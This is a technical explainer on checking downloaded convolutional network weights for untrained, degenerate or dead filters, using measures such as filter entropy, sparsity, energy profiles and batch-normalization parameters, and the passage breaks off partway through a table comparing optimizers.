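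Most image categories also differed little, and the exceptions reflect which models were available more than the images themselves. The handwriting category consists entirely of the deliberately oversized networks, the plants category contains one model with 7,232 filters, and the textures category contains one GAN discriminator. Models trained on computer-generated fractals were a milder exception, with an unusually wide spread on the first component but fewer degenerated layers than average.

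Drift between layers grew with the distance between them, and the last tenth of the depth was the most distinct. When Gavrikov and Keuper compared different models at the same relative depth, the pattern varied by task. Classifiers differed most from one another in their first and last layers, segmentation models in their deeper layers, and object detectors only in the first tenth. Comparing an early layer with an average over the whole network would mix these effects.

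### Why the medical models stood out

The medical categories were the most striking outliers in the collection, with hotspots in their distributions and extreme sparsity through the last 80% of their depth. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Does Medical Imaging learn different Convolution Filters?*, examined the models one by one and found a cause other than medical scans needing different filters.

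Hotspots on every component appeared only in the three versions of CompNet, a network that separates the brain from the rest of a scan. Some of its layers had filters whose weights took only two values. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that its final stage, which compresses and rebuilds its own output, produces these filters, but the code was too tangled for them to confirm this. Each version has 1,842,688 filters, so together they dominated the medical categories. The collection lists one version under CT and the other two under MRI, but the follow-up describes all three as MRI models, so the collection's labels need checking before anyone relies on them.

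Another outlier was a ResNet-50 for chest X-rays. About 99% of its filters were near-zero, leaving only about 12,900 that were not. Unlike the other X-ray classifiers, it was trained on 512×512-pixel images instead of 256×256. Gavrikov and Keuper didn't have the data to test its accuracy, so their study leaves open whether the network was broken or far larger than it needed to be.

Gavrikov and Keuper then compared medical networks with others of the same architecture. U-Nets, a common design for segmentation, had nearly the same filters for medical scans as for cars, but very different ones for seismic data. DenseNet-121 classifiers for X-rays differed slightly from one for ImageNet. The largest difference among the DenseNets came from a pneumonia detector, even though it also worked on X-rays. Gavrikov and Keuper concluded that medical networks don't learn fundamentally different filters.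 This is tentative because there were so few models per architecture, and the seismic U-Net shows that matching the architecture doesn't remove every difference. But the original medical outlier clearly came from a badly mixed comparison group.

### Why there is no general limit for sparsity or low entropy

The upper limit for H has a firm basis in the known statistics of random initial weights, but there is no similar basis for a lower limit. Both the average H and the lowest non-outlier value fall steadily with depth, so a fixed lower limit would be too strict for deep layers or too lenient for early ones. Sparsity has no obvious cut-off either, since a third of all layers lie between 0.01 and 0.5. Gavrikov and Keuper found no meaningful general limit for either measure and advised setting one case by case.

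They did try out a provisional criterion, which counts a layer as degenerated if

H ≥ T_H − 0.02, or both H < 0.5 and S ≥ 0.14

T_H is the randomness threshold, and the 0.02 allows for noise. The other two numbers came from averages in the collection and match the mean H of the deepest layers and the highest mean S at any depth. They have no independent link to poor performance. Because the second condition requires both a low H and a high S, a layer whose filters all share one shape passes if few of them are near zero. ResNet-18's layer4.1.conv2, with an H of about 0.2 and an S of 0.0018, passes for this reason.

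The trial tested whether degenerated layers cause drift. If they did, the tasks and image categories with the most degenerated layers should also have drifted furthest from the others. Gavrikov and Keuper found no meaningful correlation. This does not fit well with their view that most of the drift in the collection comes from degeneration, or with the summary on their conference poster, which describes the distributions without degeneration as mostly independent of task, image category and depth.

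They attribute the missing correlation to the lack of well-founded limits. The test was also weak because it compared only a few groups, some with a single model. They did find that classifiers without degenerated layers drifted less from the other tasks, but they warn that raising the lower limit for H makes the remaining distributions more alike, so some of that reduction may come from the selection itself. Degeneration is a convincing explanation for individual models such as the X-ray ResNet-50, where the near-zero filters are easy to see, but it remains unproven as a general explanation of drift.

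### Choosing a reference group

The medical follow-up is a good model for choosing a reference group because it matched the architecture first, then looked for other differences. For a downloaded ResNet-18, the best references are other ResNet-18s, compared layer by layer. Corresponding layers have the same relative depth and the same number of filters, which removes the effect of layer size on H. If there are too few networks of the same design, the next choice is others from the same family, provided their layers are large enough for H to be reliable.

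Next, the reference models should have been trained on data similar in amount and difficulty to that of the network under test. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 may have far more capacity than it needs, so it is a poor reference for an ImageNet model. The oversized networks are easy to exclude because their names in the collection begin with "hso". Adversarially trained models should also be excluded unless the network under test was trained the same way.

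Matching the subject of the images seems less important, and later experiments support this for depthwise filters. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2024) trained a small ConvNeXt, a type of convolutional network, on several image sets. They copied the depthwise filters from one network to another, froze them, and trained the remaining weights on the new images. A cat and dog breed classifier was 9.5 percentage points more accurate with filters from food photographs than with frozen filters from its own training set, but a food classifier was 9.1 points less accurate with filters from the pet photographs. The food set has about 75,000 training images and the pet set about 4,000. Filters from the larger set generally worked better whatever the subject. A reference group can therefore reasonably mix subjects if its training sets are of similar size.

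All files should go through the same conversion, for the reasons given in the previous section. Ranking the network among its references at each layer then works better than comparing it with their mean, which a few very sparse layers can distort. For drift, the network is unusual only if the D values between it and the references are clearly higher than the D values between the references themselves.

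Even a good network can have layers that look odd by chance. With 20 references, a sound network of the same kind has a 1 in 21 chance of having the lowest H at any given layer. If its 16 layers varied independently, it would have a 54% chance of having the lowest H in at least one of them. A value far outside the range of the references, or the same deviation in many neighbouring layers, is therefore much stronger evidence than a single lowest value.

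### Bias in the collection and newer alternatives

Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge that their data lean toward classifiers and natural images, and that some tasks and image categories overlap so closely that their effects are hard to separate. Any distribution that pools filters also mostly reflects the large models, because a ResNet-50 has 1,257,472 filters of size 3×3, about 174 times as many as the small MobileNetV2. Averages over layers, such as the mean H of 0.69, give more weight to models with many layers. A user can avoid both problems by computing values for each model before comparing models.

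The collection also contains only models from 2022 or earlier. No larger collection of 3×3 filters with published values of H and S seems to have appeared since, but several newer studies cover other filters or have better records of how training went.

Many recent convolutional networks use large depthwise filters, for which the 3×3 values are unsuitable. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) studied more than a million 7×7 depthwise filters and a similar number of 5×5 ones in *Unveiling the Unseen*. Most of them fell into about ten recurring shapes, such as a bright centre with a dark surround, whereas filters from regular convolutions showed no visible pattern. In a small ConvNeXtV2, 97% of the filters matched one of these shapes, compared with 57% in a ConvMixer, so reference values for depthwise filters also depend on the architecture.

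Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, reduced the number of shapes to eight. They replaced each of the 49,632 depthwise filters in the largest ConvNeXtV2 with one of these eight, after multiplying it by one number and adding another. Without retraining, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 86.3% to 82.8%. With eight random filters instead, it fell to 0.09%, about the same as guessing. The smaller models lost more accuracy, and ConvNeXtV2-Tiny fell from 83.0% to 76.7%.

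Given this result, a user who rejects a network for its low variety of shapes could be rejecting a good model. If every filter were an exact copy of this kind, the cloud would extend in at most nine directions (the eight shapes plus a constant), and H couldn't exceed log₁₀ 9 = 0.954. The maximum for 7×7 filters is 1.690, so a strong modern network could score little more than half of the maximum.

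*A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues, 2025) may be the most useful newer resource for judging undertraining. It contains more than 60,000 sets of weights, saved at different epochs from about 2,500 networks. The networks vary in size relative to their data and in the noisiness of their training, so some are underfitted, too small or overfitted, while others are in good condition. These labels are based on measures of the loss, which need data to compute, so someone would still have to calculate H and S from the stored weights. Only the ResNets would help here, because the other image models are vision transformers, which don't rely on 3×3 filters. Unlike CNN Filter DB, the collection includes a record of which networks were in a poor state.

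*Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) adds a collection of ResNet-18s trained with varied settings. Measuring drift between these networks would show how much of it comes from ordinary differences in training, which the retraining baseline does not measure. The paper also provides ResNet-18s with backdoors, which are deliberately planted hidden triggers that make a network give a wrong answer.

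A larger collection of models isn't necessarily a better reference. One collection in the survey by Han and colleagues has more than 1.7 million entries, but they are all versions of a three-layer convolutional network with many of its weights removed, so they would be of little use for judging a deep layer of a ResNet-50.

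## Checking whether a layer was trained

One can check whether a layer was trained by comparing its variance entropy (H) with the values that random filters produce in a layer of the same size. A match is good evidence that the weights are still close to their initial values. It is weaker evidence that the network performs badly, because some networks do well with random filters. Filters can also look trained in a network that has learned nothing about its task.

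### The randomness threshold

Random filters have a lower H in small layers than in large ones, so the threshold T_H, above which a layer counts as random, has to rise with the number of filters n.

Gavrikov and Keuper derived it by simulation in *CNN Filter DB*. They drew n random 3×3 filters from a standard normal distribution and computed H, for n = 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2²¹ (about 2.1 million). They repeated this 1,000 times for each n, kept the lowest H, and fitted an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) to these lowest values:

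T_H(n) = 1.26 / (1 + e^(−0.89 × (log₂ n − 2.30))) − 0.31

For example, a first layer with three colour input channels and 64 output channels has 192 filters. Log₂ 192 is 7.58, so the exponent is −0.89 × 5.28 = −4.70, and e^(−4.70) is 0.0091. Dividing 1.26 by 1.0091 and subtracting 0.31 gives a threshold of 0.939. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels has 4,096 filters and a threshold of 0.950.

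| Filters in the layer | T_H | Typical H of random filters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.72 | about 0.8 |
| 64 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 192 | 0.939 | 0.943 |
| 4,096 | 0.950 | 0.954 |
| 262,144 | 0.950 | 0.954 |

The threshold is of little use for very small layers. The first layers in the collection have an average H of 0.75, so a sound layer of 16 filters could easily exceed its threshold of 0.72. For two filters, the formula gives a slightly negative threshold, so every pair counts as random.

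The curve is also only an approximate fit. A few in every hundred random layers of 192 filters would fall just below 0.939 and so not count as random. Random layers of 4,096 filters almost never have an H below 0.953, yet a layer of that size at 0.951 counts as random even though training has changed it slightly. The published constants are rounded to two decimal places, which alone could shift the curve by up to 0.01. The margin of 0.02 that Gavrikov and Keuper subtracted in their provisional criterion for degenerated layers covers errors of this size.

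A more direct method is to generate 1,000 random layers of the same size as the real one and see whether the real layer's H falls within their range. This avoids the fitted curve, so it also works for 5×5 and 7×7 filters, to which the published constants don't apply. The spread of the random weights doesn't matter, because H depends only on the ratios between the singular values. Drawing the weights from a uniform distribution, as PyTorch does by default, instead of a normal one makes almost no difference.

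*The Power of Linear Combinations* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2023) divides H by T_H, so a value of 1 or more indicates random filters. The *torchconvquality* documentation describes the package's entropy values in nearly the same way, so they are probably on this scale. If so, the value of 0.9162 for ResNet-18's layer2.0.conv1 corresponds to an H of about 0.87, well below the threshold.

### Never trained or stopped early

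Gavrikov and Keuper trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and saved its weights every ten epochs, beginning right after initialization. At first, the coefficients along every principal component followed a bell curve. During training, the spread along the main components stayed about the same, while the spread along the minor ones shrank. This makes the nine components' shares of the variation less equal, which lowers H.

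The bell curves of the untrained network also helped Gavrikov and Keuper find models in their collection whose trained weights had failed to load. Loading can fail without an error message. PyTorch, for instance, has a setting that skips any layer whose name in the file doesn't match its name in the program, leaving that layer with its random initial weights. They expect an untrained network to have an H of at least T_H in every layer and virtually no near-zero filters. A user who finds this pattern should first check that the weights loaded correctly, since the downloaded file may be good.

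There is much less evidence on networks that stopped training early. It comes from this one ResNet-9, and Gavrikov and Keuper show only the distributions of its coefficients, without H or accuracy for each checkpoint. A simple calculation suggests that H would fall below the threshold early. Suppose that a layer of 4,096 filters starts with equal spread in all nine directions, and that training leaves the spread unchanged in three of them and reduces it in the other six. H falls below T_H once the standard deviation in those six has dropped by about 15%, and below T_H − 0.02 once it has dropped by about 30%.

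The training settings lead to the same conclusion. Gavrikov and Keuper raised the learning rate gradually to 0.1 over the first 30 epochs and lowered it again over the remaining 70. They used a weight decay of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9. The momentum carries most of each step over into the next, which makes the decay roughly ten times as fast. Decay alone would therefore reduce the initial weights to around 5% of their size by epoch 10. By the first checkpoint after initialization, the weights would consist almost entirely of what training had added. A network stopped halfway through such a run would probably pass the check, although its accuracy could still be well below that of a fully trained network.

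So a high H can indicate that training barely began, but a lower H doesn't mean that training finished. Computing H for the thousands of saved checkpoints in the collection by Schürholt and colleagues would show how quickly it falls during training.

Too little training data is even harder to detect. Gavrikov and Keuper hypothesized that it is a cause of degenerated filters, but even a small image set contains many patches for a 3×3 filter to learn from. A thousand images of 32×32 pixels contain 900,000 patches, enough to give the first layer normal-looking filters even if there are far too few images for the network to learn the classes.

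### Discriminators that look random after training

The clearest false alarms come from the discriminators of generative adversarial networks (GANs). A discriminator learns to tell real images from those made by a generator, a second network trained against it. In their earlier study of 391 models, Gavrikov and Keuper found that the coefficients of discriminator filters had nearly the same spread along every component and followed a bell curve, just as initial weights do. They concluded that successful training leaves the discriminator "confused" because the generated images become too good for it to tell apart from real ones.

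This explanation seems incomplete. A discriminator in that position has little left to learn, but that wouldn't make its filters random again. It must have told the images apart earlier to guide the generator, and the patterns it used should still be in its weights.

A layer that counts as random may still have learned something, if what it learned is small compared with its initial weights. Suppose training adds one pattern to a random layer of 4,096 filters, and the pattern's variance is 40% of the variance the initial weights have in that direction. H falls only from 0.954 to 0.951, so the layer still counts as random.

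The result could also be specific to one design. Four of the discriminators in the larger collection are from the Progressive GAN family, three trained on faces and one on textures. The collection includes the matching generators, so comparing them with the discriminators would show whether the whole family has unusual weights. Until someone does this, a random-looking discriminator is no reason to think that training failed.

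### Networks that work with random filters

A network can perform well even when its 3×3 filters are untrained. Gavrikov and Keuper froze every filter larger than 1×1 in standard classifiers at its random initial values, then trained the rest of each network as usual, including the 1×1 layers.

On CIFAR-10, freezing the filters reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, ResNet-101, a wide ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 by only 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, but it reduced the accuracy of several smaller ResNets by at least 16 points. On ImageNet, freezing reduced accuracy by 35.34 points for ResNet-18 and by between 3.21 and 8.19 points for the other models.

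The difference comes from the position of the 1×1 layers. In ResNet-50, a 1×1 layer follows each 3×3 layer and computes weighted sums of its output channels. Because convolution is linear, a weighted sum of outputs is the same as the output of a weighted sum of filterbanks:

v₁(W₁ ∗ X) + v₂(W₂ ∗ X) + … = (v₁W₁ + v₂W₂ + …) ∗ X

Here X is the input, W₁ and W₂ are random filterbanks, v₁ and v₂ are learned weights in the 1×1 layer, and ∗ is convolution. With enough random filterbanks, the learned weights can combine them into almost any filterbank the network needs. For a single input channel, nine random 3×3 filters almost always span the nine-dimensional space of 3×3 filters, so they can be combined into any 3×3 filter. ResNet-18 has no 1×1 layers in this position, so it has to use the random filters as they are.

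In most real networks the equation holds only approximately, because an activation function separates the two layers. To avoid this, Gavrikov and Keuper modified ResNet-18d, a variant of ResNet-18, by inserting a 1×1 layer directly after each 3×3 layer. They then increased the number of filterbanks that fed into each 1×1 layer. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet.

| Version of ResNet-18d | Frozen random filters | Trained filters |
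|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.85% | 72.60% |
| With 1×1 layers | 61.28% | 71.82% |
| With 1×1 layers and 8 times the filterbanks | 71.30% | 71.88% |
| With 1×1 layers and 64 times the filterbanks | 72.46% | 71.94% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. But the overall trend clearly shows that with enough combinations, random filters do about as well as trained ones. On CIFAR-10, averaged over four runs, a 20-layer ResNet with frozen random filters and 128 times the filterbanks reached 91.89%, compared with 91.60% for the ordinary version. This network was also somewhat more robust to weak adversarial attacks, although Gavrikov and Keuper, who ran the experiment, consider this mainly of academic interest.

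The architecture of a downloaded network therefore affects how to interpret a random-looking layer. If all the 3×3 layers of a ResNet-18 look random, its accuracy is probably very poor, though not necessarily as low as guessing. The original ResNet-18d with frozen filters still reached 37.85%, whereas guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. In a ResNet-50 whose 3×3 layers all look random, the 1×1 layers may have made up for them.

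If no activation function separates a 3×3 layer from the 1×1 layer after it, a user can multiply the two sets of weights and measure H on the combined filters. Gavrikov and Keuper did this for their 20-layer ResNets. With few random filterbanks, even the combined filters looked almost random. With many, H settled slightly below that of the ordinary network in the first layer but stayed well above it in the last. Combining the weights is therefore worth trying, but some working networks will still look untrained.

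Few people would publish a network with deliberately frozen filters, but ordinary training can also leave layers that a network barely needs. Gavrikov and Keuper cite work by Zhang and colleagues, who reset entire convolution layers to random weights after training and found that some networks lost hardly any accuracy. The number of layers that could be reset this way depended on the architecture and the difficulty of the problem. If one layer looks random and the rest look normal, the network may therefore barely use that layer.

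The check could also wrongly pass an untrained network, since some researchers have designed initial filters that already resemble trained ones. H can't detect this because the threshold assumes that the initial weights are independent of one another.

A second check, for filters of 5×5 and above, is to compute the variance of the weights at each position. Gavrikov and Keuper found that in trained filters of this size, the central weights varied most and the outer ones stayed largely constant, while combinations of random filters varied equally at every position. The check is not useful for 3×3 filters, where the effect is barely visible.

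### A trained-looking first layer after training on random labels

Filters that are clearly not random may still have learned nothing about the network's task. The best evidence comes from the first layer. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) compared that layer's filters with the training images.

They started with small patches from the training images, the same size as the filters. A 3×3 patch of a colour image has 27 values. Principal component analysis of these patches gives 27 patterns, from smooth areas of colour, which account for most of the variation, to fine detail, which accounts for very little. The energy profile of the layer measures how strongly its filterbanks respond to each pattern:

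eᵢ² = ((w₁ · uᵢ)² + (w₂ · uᵢ)² + … + (w_K · uᵢ)²) / K

Here uᵢ is the i-th pattern, w₁ to w_K are the K filterbanks, and the dot means multiplying matching values and adding the products. Random filterbanks respond about equally to every pattern, so their profile is flat. Trained filterbanks respond most to patterns of intermediate detail and less to very smooth or very fine patterns.

Chowers and Weiss compared profiles by their correlation, where 1 means the same shape and 0 means no relation. The table shows results for VGG11, an 11-layer classifier. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs.

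| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trainings with different random seeds | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Before and after training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| Trained on true labels and on random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The last row matters most for a weight-only check. With random labels, each training image is assigned to a class by chance, so the network can only memorise the training images and does no better than guessing on new ones. Yet its first layer has almost the same energy profile as that of a useful classifier. A normal profile therefore shows that the layer was trained on natural images, but not that the network learned to recognise anything.

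The usual profile isn't necessary for good accuracy either. When Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer of VGG networks at its random initial values and trained the rest on CIFAR-10, the deeper networks performed as well as they did with a trained first layer. The later layers evidently made up for the random filters. So you can't tell much about a deep network's accuracy from whether its first layer looks random or trained.

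H would probably be misleading in the same way. An uneven energy profile means the filters vary more in some directions than in others, which usually lowers H. The first layer of a network trained on random labels should therefore pass the randomness check. Any signs of wrong labels would have to come from other measures, such as the spectrum of a layer's weight matrix.

Training on random labels can still speed up later training, however. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 others with real ones. With some settings, it learned the second set faster than a network starting from scratch, even after they scaled its weights back to their original size, but its final accuracy was lower. With other settings, the first round of training slowed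 the second.

Maennel and colleagues traced part of the benefit to the first layer. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, training on random labels aligns the principal components of the filters with those of the image patches. The proof relies on symmetry. The initial weights have no preferred direction and random labels carry no information, so only the images can determine which directions stand out in the filters. In their experiments, the filters also aligned this way when trained on real labels.

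Alignment alone doesn't show that a layer was trained. A random layer's weights spread equally in all directions, so the definition of alignment counts it as aligned with any set of images. The energy profile, which records how strongly a layer responds to each component, distinguishes a trained layer from a random one.

### How the energy profile changes during training

Chowers and Weiss explain why the labels matter so little by analysing a much simpler network. It has a single convolution layer and no activation function, and its output is an average over all positions. Training minimises the squared error. In this network, each patch component can be treated separately. If z is the average filter's coefficient for one component, a step of gradient descent is

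z ← z − η(λ²z − b)

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the typical size of the component in the training patches, and b measures how closely the component is related to the labels. Starting from zero, t steps give

z = b × (1 − (1 − ηλ²)^t) / λ²

If the labels have no real connection with individual patch components, b reflects only chance correlations in the training set. With enough patches, the size of these correlations is proportional to λ. Replacing b with λ, and leaving out constants that are the same for every component, gives the energy after t steps:

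e ∝ |1 − (1 − ηλ²)^t| / λ

The full formula also has a small term for the initial weights. The labels no longer appear in the formula, so true and random labels can produce the same profile.

For example, with a learning rate of 0.1, a strong component (λ = 1) gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.651 after 10 steps, and a weak one (λ = 0.1) gives (1 − 0.999¹⁰) / 0.1 = 0.0996, so the filters respond about 6.5 times as much to the strong component. After 1,000 steps, the values are 1.00 and 6.32, so the ratio falls to 0.16.

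| Steps (t) | Strong component | Weak component | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 6.32 | 0.16 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |

Training thus learns the strong, smooth patterns first and then finer detail. If it continued forever, the response to each component would be proportional to 1/λ. The weak components would then contribute as much to the layer's output as the strong ones, which is known as whitening. Real training stops earlier, so the response is greatest for components of intermediate strength. Maennel and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they trained small fully connected networks on artificial data.

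The formula fits real networks well despite its simplifications. Chowers and Weiss report average correlations with the measured profiles of 0.90 on ImageNet, 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA, compared with 0.1 for random initial filters. The formula assumes that different patches of an image are uncorrelated, which is false for photographs. In their measurements, colours ten pixels apart had a correlation above 0.5.

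The t that makes the formula best match a network's profile isn't a count of training steps, because Chowers and Weiss fixed the learning rate and searched for the t that fit best. A short run with a high learning rate can also produce nearly the same profile as a longer run with a lower one. The fitted t could become a test for early stopping only if someone showed, on checkpoints from known training runs, that it rises steadily with training and that low values go with poor accuracy.

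### When the profile is unusual, and the images it requires

A well-trained network can have an unusual profile if its labels depend directly on the content of small patches. Chowers and Weiss tested this for each of 27 patch components by sorting the CIFAR-10 images by how much of the component they contained and dividing them into ten equal classes. In the example they describe in most detail, the correlation between the profiles for true and random labels dropped to around zero. For ordinary object classes in CIFAR-10 and a ten-class part of ImageNet, individual components had almost no correlation with the labels. A network that grades blur or recognises surface textures might be closer to the artificial case, so an odd first layer would be weak evidence that it was poorly trained.

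The profile also depends on the training images. When Chowers and Weiss strengthened one component in all of them, the profile changed as the formula predicted. The patches for this check should therefore come from images similar to the training set, with colours scaled the same way, and should be the same size as the first layer's filters.

Computing the energy profile requires image patches as well as the weight file, although no image has to pass through the network. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) uses 3.1 million ImageNet patches of 11×11 pixels for this calculation, matching the filter size in the first layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. A 3×3 layer would need far fewer patches for stable components, because each patch would have only 27 values instead of 363.

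The main advantage of this check is that it works with unlabelled images. If labels were available, an accuracy test would be more informative. The energy profile can show whether the first layer has moved away from its random start, but it doesn't test the deeper layers.

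## Finding dead filters

Some filters in a trained network have no effect on its answers. Sparsity (S), the share of near-zero filters in a layer, misses some of these and includes others that do have an effect, because batch normalization and ReLU change a filterbank's output before it reaches the next layer. The weight file includes the normalization parameters, which can be used to identify many inactive filterbanks without any images.

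### Near-zero filters, small-weight filterbanks and dead filterbanks

A near-zero filter cuts one input channel off from one output channel. In a layer with 64 input channels, the other 63 filters in the output channel's filterbank still work. Batch normalization can't restore the near-zero filter, because it multiplies the whole filterbank by the same number.

But if all 64 filters are small, normalization scales their output back up, so S may count them all as near-zero even though the channel works normally.

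Normalization can't fully rescale very weak responses, because it adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With PyTorch's default constant of 0.00001, responses with a standard deviation of 0.01 are scaled to 0.95 instead of 1, but those at 0.001 reach only 0.30 and those at 0.0001 only 0.03. The file stores each channel's variance, so a user can check whether a channel's responses are this weak.

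Small weights are common in normalized layers. In *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), weight decay shrank two normalized layers much more than an output layer without normalization.

A dead filterbank can have weights of ordinary size. Its channel outputs zero because every response is negative after normalization, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. None of its filters count toward S.

| Case | Filter weights | Normalization parameters | Output channel |
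|---|---|---|---|
| Near-zero filter | One 3×3 grid is tiny | No sign of it | Loses one of its inputs |
| Small-weight filterbank | Every grid is small | Ordinary scale, small stored variance | Works normally |
| Dead filterbank | Often ordinary | Shift far below zero compared with the scale | Always zero |

### Reading a channel from its scale and shift

If z is a channel's response after normalization has subtracted the average and divided by the standard deviation, the value that reaches ReLU is

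y = γz + β

where γ is the learned scale and β the learned shift. PyTorch files list them as the normalization layer's "weight" and "bias".

A channel with a scale of 0.001 and a shift of −0.5 is dead, because its result is positive only if the response is more than 500 standard deviations above average. An average response gives −0.5, and one ten standard deviations above average gives −0.49. During training, a batch of 128 images with 32×32 outputs gives 131,072 responses per channel, and none of them can be more than 362 standard deviations from their average, whatever their distribution. In use, the network replaces the batch averages with stored ones, so this limit no longer strictly applies, but a response 500 standard deviations above average is still implausible.

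For a positive scale, z must exceed −β/γ. *How Does BN Increase Collapsed Neural Network Filters?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) estimates the share of responses above this point as Φ(β/γ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The estimate assumes that responses follow a bell curve, which is most plausible in layers with many input channels.

| Scale | Shift | z must exceed | Share of positive responses | Reading |
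|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.5 | 500 | 0% | Dead |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 5 | 0.00003% | Uncertain |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.6% | Rarely active |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | −500 | 100% | Nearly constant |

If its output is 32×32, the uncertain channel would give about 15 positive responses over all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Real responses can have more extreme values than a bell curve, so only running the network on data can settle whether this channel matters. The nearly constant channel outputs about 0.5 for every image, so it isn't dead, but anyone who deletes it must add the effect of that constant to the next layer.

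The scale alone is often enough to identify a dead filter. In *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018) first counted a filter as inactive if its largest output over all the training images was below 10⁻¹². They also made a count from the weight file alone, using filters whose scale was below 0.001 in absolute value. In a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with the Adam optimizer and a moderate penalty on large weights, 71% of filters were inactive by the first measure and 70% by the second. Setting the channels with tiny scales to zero did not change the test error.

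The two tests give different results when nothing shrinks the scale of a dead channel. With Adam and no penalty, 3% of the filterbanks never activated, yet none had a tiny scale. Many training programs exempt normalization parameters from weight decay, so the ratio of shift to scale is more reliable than the scale alone.

### Cases that need a run on data

In a ResNet-18, the normalization scale and shift can identify dead filterbanks only in the first convolution of each block. The second convolution's output is added to the skip connection before ReLU, so a constant −0.5 lowers the skip connection's value instead of becoming zero. If a converter has merged normalization into the convolution, the scale and shift are no longer available separately.

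Dead filters are harder to identify with activation functions other than ReLU. Leaky ReLU, for instance, multiplies negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.01, so it never reduces a channel's output entirely to zero. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) defines an inactive unit differently for each family of functions. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) found that the unused part of a network with smooth activation functions was usually a mixture of channels, which counting channels one by one can miss.

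Running data through the network can also make a live filter look dead if no image in the sample activates it. Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, found that 512 training images were enough to track dead filterbanks in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and they used 2,048 for ImageNet. But a filter that responds to one image in 1,000 has a 60% chance of not responding to any of 512 random images.

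The sample should include every class. In *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026), the share of dead units in a fully connected layer rose late in training from 14% to 24% on CIFAR-10 and from 20% to 56% on CIFAR-100. Most of these units were inactive for some classes and active for others, so a sample that lacked some classes would make too many of them look dead.

The next layer's filters can provide supporting evidence without data. *Spec2Weights* (2026) proves that weights applied to an always-zero input receive no gradient from the loss, so they only shrink under weight decay. If one of the 64 input channels in the example layer is dead, all 128 filters applied to it should shrink toward zero. A user can mark the layer's near-zero filters on a grid with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. A fully marked column suggests a dead filterbank in the previous layer, while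 a fully marked row is a filterbank with small weights, which may work normally.

### How training produces dead filterbanks

Mehta and colleagues trace dead filterbanks to an imbalance between the loss and the penalty on large weights. Where ReLU outputs zero, a tiny change to the filterbank's weights doesn't change the output, so the loss gives them no gradient. A channel with a negative shift is usually active at fewer than half of all positions, and some channels, which Mehta and colleagues call selective, respond to only a few images. But the penalty shrinks the weights and the scale at every step. A selective channel therefore shrinks many times for each update that could strengthen it, and a strong enough penalty eventually removes it.

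Once a channel is silent on every training image, it seldom recovers. Zhou and colleagues point out that weight decay multiplies its scale and shift by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. A scale of 0.1 and a shift of −1 may become 0.001 and −0.01, but the normalized value z must still exceed 10 for the channel to activate. The channel can revive only if something else changes, such as its inputs. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that over 99% of the filterbanks that died under Adam were still dead at the end of training. With gradient descent and momentum, about 75% stayed dead, and most revivals came when the learning rate fell.

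### Why Adam with L2 regularization produces more

The penalty can take two forms. Weight decay shrinks each weight directly, while L2 regularization adds λw to the gradient, where λ sets the strength. In plain gradient descent the two have the same effect, but in Adam they don't. Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, and the L2 term goes through this division as well. In a silent channel the L2 term is the whole gradient, so the division cancels its size:

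step ≈ η × λw / |λw| = ±η

The weight moves toward zero by about the full learning rate η at each step, however weak the penalty is.

Suppose a weight is 0.05 and λ is 0.0001. Once the larger gradients from before the channel died have faded from Adam's running average, Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 brings the weight close to zero in about 50 steps. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the weight by 0.99999 per step, so shrinking the weight to 1% of its size takes about 460,000 steps. Momentum of 0.9 would shorten this to about 46,000.

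In *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks*, Yaguchi, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) trained a network with 1,000 hidden units to classify handwritten digits. With Adam and L2 regularization, 70% of the units ended with weights of practically zero, compared with none under gradient descent with momentum. The accuracies were almost equal, at 98.43% and 98.35%. Adam without L2 also produced no such units.

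Mehta and colleagues ran the broader comparison with their seven-layer network, which has 1,856 filterbanks. The table shows the share of filterbanks that never activated on the training images and the test accuracy. "SGD" means gradient descent on small batches, here with momentum.

| Training | CIFAR-10: dead | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-100: dead | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, L2 of 0.00001 | 0% | 89.5% | 0% | 61.0% |
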